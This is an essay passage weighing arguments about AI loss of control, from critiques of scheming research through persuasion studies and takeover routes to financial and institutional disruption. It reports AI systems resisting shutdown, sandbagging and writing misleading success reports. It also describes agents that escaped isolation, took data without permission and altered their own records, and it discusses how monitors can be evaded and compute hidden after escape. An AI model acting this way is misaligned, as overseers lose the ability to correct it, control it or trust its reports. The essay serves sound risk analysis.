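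The May experiments are less open to this objection. Anthropic published its scenarios after these models had finished pretraining, so the models could not have read about them. They could still have guessed that the scenes were staged, but if they did, they still misbehaved before the new training.

### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, many researchers believed they had taught apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming repeats the same mistakes. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and say they want better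 evidence because they take the risk seriously.

Some critics say this research relies too much on anecdotes. GPT-4 became notorious for lying to a freelance worker by posing as a blind person, but few accounts mention that a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. The critics also say many studies lack a proper comparison. In research on "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, some models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

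Their third objection is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, and nobody is alarmed. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing the same thing. In the blackmail test, the researchers had also ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" for a system that can play many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster without becoming one.

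Later studies have answered some of these criticisms. *SchemeArena* compares models with and without a goal, Google DeepMind removed the conflict between instructions, and Biyani and colleagues counted responses across thousands of tests instead of selecting the most striking ones. The results partly support the critics. The studies found that explicit goals, unclear orders and doubts about the sender cause much of the bad behaviour, but that some disobedience remained when the order was clear.

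The objection that test scenarios are contrived is weaker against misbehaviour in everyday work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that write reports convincing reviewers they have achieved something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer is looking for that exact kind of cheating. This evidence is partly anecdotal, because it comes from one researcher's experience and gives no rate, but nobody built a scenario to provoke the behaviour.

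Readings of a model's internal activity offer evidence that doesn't depend on its words. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that the model's internal activity suggested it recognised these actions as transgressive. Summerfield and colleagues could object that "recognised" is another loose word, but the finding makes simple confusion a less likely explanation in those cases.

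The actor comparison is a good reason not to infer a fixed character from one performance. It is a weaker reason to discount the danger, because an agent's commands take effect, unlike an actor's pretend actions. The dessert comparison has a similar weakness, because wavering over a shutdown order matters more than wavering over dessert. If staged scenes are poor evidence that a model is dangerous, good behaviour in them is also poor evidence that it is safe.

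### Inferences about more capable systems

In the ShutdownMod shutdown tests with a signature check, Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, did worst, and some leading closed models were among the best. This counts against a simple link between greater ability and more resistance to shutdown. However, the leading models have probably also had more safety training, and they may be better at spotting a test. Behaviour also doesn't improve steadily as models advance, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than an earlier Claude model.

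Realistic tests help with the second problem. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.79 for tests built from real developers' sessions, 0.81 for genuine use, and at least 0.95 for tests built from standard benchmarks. A more capable model might detect clues that these two missed. The tests also start only when someone asks the model to stop, so they would record no failure if a model persuaded its operator not to ask.

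A model could also hide its abilities by covertly underperforming on tests. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra doing this, in a passage quoted by Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes many favourable alignment results but warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

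Even if a model behaves normally during tests, the results can rule out only fairly common failures. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. With today's agents, people can usually repair the damage. For a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, developers would want a much lower rate. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, all with the system behaving as it would in real use.

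Readings of a model's internal activity can't yet make up for this. To help monitor its models, Anthropic uses tools that translate that activity into text, but Lindsey's team says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

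## Whether greater intelligence would bring power over people

Premise 4 of the argument is that an AI's abilities would give it power that people cannot check. Intelligence here means ability at cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, writing programs and making plans. Power means the ability to change the world even when others try to prevent it. Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, while working with Claude. A technician who can cut the electricity to a data centre has some power over Claude, but skill at mathematics gives Claude no power over anyone.

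The argument therefore has to show that greater intelligence would lead to power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat ability as only one of several conditions for a dangerous autonomous system in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Such a system would also need freedom to act, access to things that matter, a way to keep running, skill at strategy, and safeguards too weak to stop it. Intelligence could help a system meet each of these conditions but would not guarantee that it met any of them.

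*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into five kinds. Economic power works through markets and supply chains, authoritative power through laws and institutions, and physical power through armies, police and infrastructure. The other two are the power to decide what people accept as fact and the power to shape how they interpret it. AI's influence so far is mostly of the last two kinds, so premise 4 depends largely on whether skill with words and code can be turned into economic, authoritative and physical power.

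### Copies, money and inventions

A single AI that was only as good as one person would have little power, but a company can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could do the work of millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. They add that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would make this workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

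Numbers alone don't bring power. A few dozen guards can hold a thousand prisoners because the prisoners have no money, few tools and little private communication. But AI agents with internet access might get all three.

An AI could earn money, for example by selling software, and spend it on computing time and human labour. Hiring people would make up for its lack of a body, and someone paid to install a computer would not need to know that the customer is an AI. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) discusses Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages for one another, and asks what will happen when agents start offering people money for tasks. He raises this only as a question. An AI would also face ordinary obstacles, because banks check who their customers are and large unexplained payments attract attention.

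New technology could bring more power than money would. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. An AI acting for itself might try the same thing, but it would need factories, materials and people to build its designs.

### Measured persuasion

An AI that could talk people into almost anything would need few other abilities to gain power over them. In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman said he expects superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness more thoroughly than most of its other possible sources of power.

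Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

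Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times the compute of the largest would add about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. These results count against the idea that a more intelligent system would automatically find the perfect words for each person, although model size is only a rough measure of intelligence.

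The next study compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. AI still did better than every group:

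| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Afterwards, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly. But when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed, its lead disappeared.

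Without that restriction, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The conversations with the most factual claims were the most persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information than a human could type, and participants were bad at noticing when it was wrong. A developer worried about an AI influencing its supervisors could therefore limit how much it writes to them, though this would make the AI less useful.

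AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

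These results are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in a single text conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could control people. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked to the AI for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. A laboratory's own staff, however, may talk to the same AI every day for years. The experiments didn't test whether repeated contact could keep the effect from fading, or whether staff could learn to recognise the AI's tactics.

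### Computer intrusion

Breaking into computers is a more direct route to power, because computers control money, machinery and other AI systems. Clark describes a test in which agents found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it in about 53 per cent of those cases, and copied themselves in 88 per cent of the cases where the exploit worked. They therefore completed the whole sequence about 37 per cent of the time, though they had ready-made tools for the last stage. That rate is high enough to be worrying, but each further stage in a longer operation would reduce the chance of success.

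Chan and colleagues report that in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity problems set up a makeshift message board and coordinated through it. They got onto the internet without permission, took private information from Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The agents used their skill to gain access that nobody had granted, which is the step required for premise 4, although people regained control.

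Defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both speed up and keep pace with each other. The best closed models are some months ahead of open ones, so defenders with access to them have time to find weaknesses first. This helps a large bank more than a small hospital, which may take months to install a fix.

### The argument that AI is normal technology

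The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the claim that greater intelligence would bring power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can and should control, and that its effects will arrive over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

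A passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) divides intelligence into capability and power and argues that the word's vagueness has confused the debate. It attributes human power more to tools than to raw intelligence. People a few thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but couldn't cross an ocean in a day. On this view, AI is another tool, so the people who use it become more capable as it improves.

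This is a good argument against the idea that a clever mind is powerful by itself. It is less convincing when applied to an AI agent that can use tools, because the software, machines and written knowledge that make people powerful could do the same for the agent.

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the argument of their paper "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They argued that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, an AI that doubled its skill at medicine would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients. They also argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene.

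Narayanan's main historical example, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. Electricity brought substantial gains only after factories had changed their layout, hiring and training to suit it, which took 40 years.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The factory example also fits some dangers better than others, because a company has to reorganise to benefit from AI, but an intruder can break in without the victim reorganising anything. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that many bottlenecks stand between AI's abilities and its effects, including harmful ones, but that this was especially true of useful effects.

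Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control an AI without first making sure it has the right aims. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. According to the newsletter, such control doesn't seem particularly hard. The OpenAI incident suggests that control is harder in practice, at least for a company in a hurry, although better use of the same methods might have prevented the damage.

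Narayanan has since qualified one part of the argument. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 he said it would hold unless something like self-improvement caused a break with the past. Two months later, he wrote that the need for human work in AI research is "essential for remaining in control", and that full self-improvement could break this balance. He still expects outside bottlenecks to prevent a superintelligence. But he considers fully automated self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses, which puts him closer to people who fear an intelligence explosion than the essay's title suggests.

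### The limits of prediction

A system that wanted to outmanoeuvre humanity would have to predict what people and machines would do, and some things are very hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size E. If the starting error is e, the forecast is useful for

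T = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate divides the starting error e by 1,000. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the error then takes about ten more doublings to reach E, which gives about 20 more days of useful forecasts. Measurements a million times more accurate give only about 40 more days. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. More intelligence could improve the forecasting method, but the AI would still need better instruments to reduce the starting error.

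*The Power of Intelligence* makes the related point that no weaker AI could do something that is impossible for a superintelligence with unlimited computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics.

Narayanan and Kapoor think human affairs similarly limit prediction. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human skill depends on training and tools as well as biology, and that forecasting is unlike chess, where enormous amounts of calculation bring a decisive advantage.

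They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The charity experiment, in which AI easily beat the professionals, is a partial test of this because giving money away has a cost. But the most anyone could lose was £1, and many donors were probably glad to help children. A stricter test would involve persuading people to do something they would later regret, which would be hard to do ethically.

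But the limits of prediction apply to everyone, and power depends on doing better than one's opponents. Twenty extra days of accurate forecasts would be worth a fortune to a grain trader. Control also doesn't always require long forecasts. A cyclist can't predict every gust of wind but stays upright by reacting quickly. These limits are a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan a takeover in detail years ahead, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could win by reacting faster than people.

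### Dependence on machines and workers

AI runs on chips in data centres, and people provide the electricity, cooling, spare parts and repairs that these need. An AI that killed its operators, or frightened them into leaving, could soon break down. Until robots can mine, build and repair almost everything, a rational AI that wanted to keep running would need a large human workforce. This is a strong argument against an AI deliberately causing sudden human extinction for its own benefit, but a weaker one against a takeover, because human rulers have always held power over people they depended on.

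Cutting the power would stop an AI only if people knew where it was running. An escaped system would lose access to most of its developer's chips, but it might not need many. If all of a developer's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, a thousandth of them could do the work of 20,000, or between 2,000 and 200,000 given the tenfold uncertainty in that estimate. A workforce of that size would be formidable, but it would be difficult to hide so much computing from the companies that own and pay for it.

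Slow experiments would also limit what an AI could gain from new inventions, as Luuk's simulations suggested. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies may need supply chains for specialised materials that don't yet exist. An AI's quickest gains would therefore probably come from software, money and persuasion, with physical technology following later.

### Rival AI systems as a check

An AI that tried to seize power might face other AI systems of similar ability. Companies and governments could use those systems to detect intrusions, check its claims and compete with it for money and chips. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others make a vaccine quickly.

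Vaccines are a poor example of how rival AI systems could check each other. As Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person. The defence would be slower even if both sides were equally intelligent. Rival systems are a better check in cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly in software.

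The check also weakens if one system gets far ahead, which Ord thinks self-improvement would make more likely, or if the systems share blind spots. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does.

Rival systems might even cooperate. The agents in the OpenAI incident coordinated although their testers had meant to keep them apart. They all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether competing companies' systems would do the same. Systems with different aims would have reasons to betray each other, as people do. But they might also share an interest in avoiding shutdown, and models from several developers have protected other models in tests.

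### Abilities that are enough, and power that people give away

An AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything to gain power over them. One that excelled at hacking, persuasion and making money might not need to be good at biology or military strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki make the broader point that even limited systems can be hard to control if people use them widely enough or let them make important decisions. However, nobody knows which combination of abilities would be enough, and a weakness in one area could ruin a plan that depended on it.

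People may also hand power to AI without a struggle. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 against a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself seems to describe a future in which company heads leave most big decisions to AI. The heads would remain formally in charge, and a board could dismiss the AI more easily than it could dismiss a chief executive with a contract. But if every competitor relied on AI and did better, a company that stopped might not survive, and this would give the AI a great deal of influence.

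Some of that power would belong to the companies that make AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides in an election used the same persuasive model, its developer could favour one side by deciding which positions the model would argue for. A few people would then have gained power, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

### Small groups that took over large societies

Small groups have several times gained power over far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's force of about 3,000 defeated an army of about 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. The Bolsheviks had roughly 24,000 members in early 1917 and seized the Russian capital that autumn.

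None of these groups won by being more intelligent than their opponents. Cortés had steel weapons, horses and tens of thousands of local allies against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. At Plassey, most of the company's soldiers were Indian, and one of the enemy commanders had secretly agreed to hold his troops back in return for the throne. The Bolsheviks took over a state that war had brought close to collapse. They all took advantage of existing divisions and weaknesses, and an AI that was good at persuasion and planning might do the same.

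The famous examples are also a biased sample, since people remember the successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spanish commander, led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four survived.

The analogy fails in other ways, some of which make an AI seem less dangerous and some more so. Cortés could feed his men on local food and get reinforcements from ports the Aztecs couldn't reach, while an AI would depend on electricity and chips from the society it was trying to control. But an AI could make many copies of itself, which Cortés couldn't do with his best officer. He also needed his local allies throughout, and they could have abandoned him. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important government work could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to seize power. Armies, power stations and government offices still need large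 human staffs, who can refuse to obey.

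## How economies and institutions could be disrupted

Premise 5 of the argument is that losing control of AI would do severe and lasting harm to economies and institutions. An AI outside human control might shut down a payment system and attack again each time engineers restored it. But AI systems could also cause a market crash or mass unemployment while doing what their owners asked. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns this second kind of harm.

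### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The trading programs behind the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices suddenly fell and rebounded, were far simpler than today's AI, and they followed their instructions. Staff at the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report's summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

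The trouble began in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis were worth $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined human traders with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

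The program sold faster when trading was heavy, and its own sales added to the trading. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their total holdings rose by only about 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, that burst alone would have added about 2,400 contracts to the next minute's sales, although almost no new buyers had appeared.

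Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, gave the US Senate the figures for the Dow Jones share index two weeks later (Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*):

| Time | What happened | Dow, change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | Nervous but orderly trading | −1.5% |
| 2:42 | E-Mini prices were falling fast | −3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds | |
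| 2:47 | The Dow reached its lowest point | −9.16% |
| 3:00 | Most shares were back near their normal prices | −4.26% |
| Close | | −3.20% |

Some individual shares fell much further. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically, which left few buyers. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 per cent, and some shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40 p.m. This kept the lasting damage small, but sales at half price were not cancelled.

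### What circuit breakers can stop

The five-second pause was an automatic circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. It worked because buyers existed but needed a moment to see that the price was wrong. But CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, observed that share prices kept falling steeply after E-Minis had stopped. The stock market had its own circuit breaker, but a 9.16 per cent fall was too small to trigger it. The exchanges soon proposed a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares if their price moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes.

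Circuit breakers pause trading, which gives people time to correct a mistake. They are a good defence against sudden sell-offs by trading programs under human control, but a poor one against a determined attacker. A pause can't make a bankrupt company solvent or restore account records that an intruder has altered, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. An AI outside human control could also wait and resume its attack when the market reopened.

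### What financial authorities said about AI in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England warned in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that financial firms using more advanced AI could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock.

Suppose ten funds each hold $10 billion of shares, and each has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to sell everything on a given day. If they decide independently, they sell $10 billion between them on an average day, and the chance that all ten sell together is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same model, the average stays the same, but on one day in ten they try to sell $100 billion at once.

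Few firms give AI that much authority yet. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risk could grow rapidly (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Banks remain more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for office work, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. In October, Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank cited a survey in which 5 per cent of asset managers gave AI at least partial autonomy over trades or investment recommendations (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*).

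Greater intelligence might help, since a program that could recognise an absurd price might have stopped selling in 2010, or started buying. But Lagarde described simulations in which AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating, and one in which a model traded on inside information and hid its reasoning from its manager. Such behaviour would make a market harder to supervise, though it would not amount to a loss of control by the stricter definitions.

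Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, raised the possibility of a market-wide "kill switch" for faulty AI trading in her speech *Agents of change*. The Bank is also running simulations with other central banks to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes, which is a problem for retail banking too. The American central banker Michael Barr warned in November that agents acting at great speed for ordinary customers could accelerate a bank run (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). Even a sound bank could run out of cash if many agents withdrew their owners' savings at once to protect them.

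Supervisors have been slow to collect the data they would need to see such problems coming. In October 2025 many were still at an early stage of monitoring AI, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). The FSB (2025) also highlighted financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers that would be hard to replace. This reliance became a practical problem in Europe in June 2026, when an American export-control order, rather than any AI malfunction, led a supplier to suspend access to two advanced models. Access to one returned within weeks, but only organisations vetted by the US government could use the other.

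The AI industry could also cause a financial crisis by disappointing its investors. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes companies that are taking on more debt while their share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts. A stall in AI progress would make a crash in AI shares more likely, although it would also make loss of control less likely. In the Fed's November survey, 87 per cent of contacts named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, but some of them meant this financial danger rather than loss of control.

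### The race to repair software

Power grids, hospitals and banks run on software that contains undiscovered flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems in the first weeks of a project to look for them. Repairing flaws has now replaced finding them as the slow part of cyber defence.

Breeden estimated that freely available models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months, which gives defenders a limited head start. If organisations could repair 500 flaws a week and nobody found any more, repairing 10,000 would take 20 weeks, which is longer than a four-month lag but shorter than an eight-month one. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, has warned that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours.

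Repairing software quickly is also risky, and the FSB (2026) cautioned in June that rushed or badly executed fixes could add to the problem. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved, and the company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. It took about a week to get nearly all of them working.

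Defenders may win this race in the long run, since a flaw stays fixed once repaired and AI can check new software before anyone uses it. The danger lies in the transition, particularly for organisations with old equipment and few engineers. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that escaped AI systems could form persistent networks that are hard to contain. Companies usually plan to recover from an attack by restoring their systems from backups, but they assume that the attacker has gone.

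Breeden suggested preparing for several firms to fail at the same time. Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, lets one bank take over another's basic services during a disruption. Breeden also asked whether the most important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. These measures would help whether a disruption came from an ordinary criminal, a faulty update or a misaligned AI, so people who disagree about premise 3 can still support them.

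### Wages and taxes if AI replaces most labour

Automation has usually raised wages in the long run because machines took over some tasks and made the remaining human work more valuable. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examined how long this could continue by modelling work as a collection of tasks that machines take over in order of complexity. In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines eventually master every task. Wages can fall even before then if automation displaces workers faster than new investment creates a need for them.

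Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once computers can do all valuable work, a person's wage approaches the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. If this cost started at $60,000 a year and halved annually, it would be $1,875 after five years, and no employer would have a reason to pay a person more for identical work. But if demand for computing power outpaces supply, its price could stay high, and so could wages.

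Labour's share of national income can fall towards zero even if wages don't fall. If workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and the total grows to 6,000 while their pay stays the same, their share drops from 60 per cent to 1 per cent and the owners of machines receive the rest.

This would also affect governments, which in rich countries get about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions. For illustration, suppose that national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, and that the government taxes workers at 30 per cent and owners at 15 per cent:

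| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Automation without growth | 10 | 90 | 16.5 |
| Automation with income up by half | 10 | 140 | 24 |
| Automation with income doubled | 10 | 190 | 31.5 |

Automation that made a country much richer would pay for generous support if the government could tax its owners. A country whose companies rented their AI from abroad might lose the wages without ever receiving the profits.

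Current employment data show no disruption on this scale. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but some signs that hiring of young people had slowed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found a stronger effect in American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark up to 2024.

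These studies count against claims that AI has already destroyed a large share of jobs. They are weaker evidence about the next few years, because they mostly cover the period before AI agents could work for hours without help. A fall in hiring can also do harm long before unemployment rises, because fewer trainees now would mean fewer experienced staff to check AI's work in ten years.

### Amdahl's law applied to society

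People who expect AI to change society slowly rely on the same limit that hard-to-automate tasks place on AI research, which computer engineers express as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a process becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three for research and paperwork and seven for trials in patients. If AI makes the research and paperwork 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.42 times faster and still takes just over seven years. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only three years, because the trials would still take seven.

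This law is a good argument against an overnight transformation of medicine, construction or farming, where testing, building and growing take time. Legal requirements also slow change, because a regulator must hear objections and an employer may have to consult staff before dismissing them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on delays of this kind when they argue that AI is a normal technology.

But the slow steps also delay repairs. By Amdahl's law, AI can therefore speed up digital harm more than physical repair. Suppose a hospital needs two days to find the cause of an attack and ten days to reinstall its computers by hand. If AI finds the cause in an hour, recovery still takes about ten days, while the attacker may have done the damage in minutes.

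People can also speed up or remove the slow steps in a process. Checking code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. A business under pressure can go further and drop the human check. Nature sets some of the delays that protect society, such as the time a tumour takes to respond to a drug, but others come from rules that people could abolish to save money.

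### Courts, legislatures and agencies

A court is a good example of a slow step. Suppose it receives 1,000 cases a year, which is the most it can decide. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to prepare and filings rise by 20 per cent as a result, the backlog reaches 1,000 cases after five years, and a new case waits a year before a judge looks at it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and many of the additional cases may be fair claims that people couldn't previously afford to bring.

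Legislatures have a similar problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. The length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling every four months. At that rate, it would double ten times in 40 months, making it about 1,000 times as long. Legislatures can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But lawmakers already knew how to send people money, and they may not know how to respond to an unfamiliar AI system.

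Using AI themselves would help institutions keep up, and Chan and colleagues recommend finding safe ways to do so. But officials could come to depend on systems they can't check. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows the harm that even very simple software can cause. To work out whether people had received too much in benefits, it spread their yearly earnings evenly over the year, so people with irregular work appeared to owe money. The government wrongly billed more than 400,000 people. Stopping the scheme took about four years and legal action, even though a clerk could have checked the calculation by hand.

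Australia could reverse the scheme because courts could still understand the calculation, and the government repaid the money. Repayment could not undo the distress, or the suicides that families linked to the debts. An agency that had replaced its caseworkers with a much more complicated AI might struggle to work out which decisions were wrong. If it then lost access to the AI, as European customers did in June 2026, it might have no staff left who could do the work.

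### The gradual-disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many such decisions, each sensible on its own. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences.
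2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
3. Companies and governments that keep people in the roles fall behind those that don't.
4. As human participation falls, votes, strikes and purchases lose their force, and leaders have less reason to care what people want.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.
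6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

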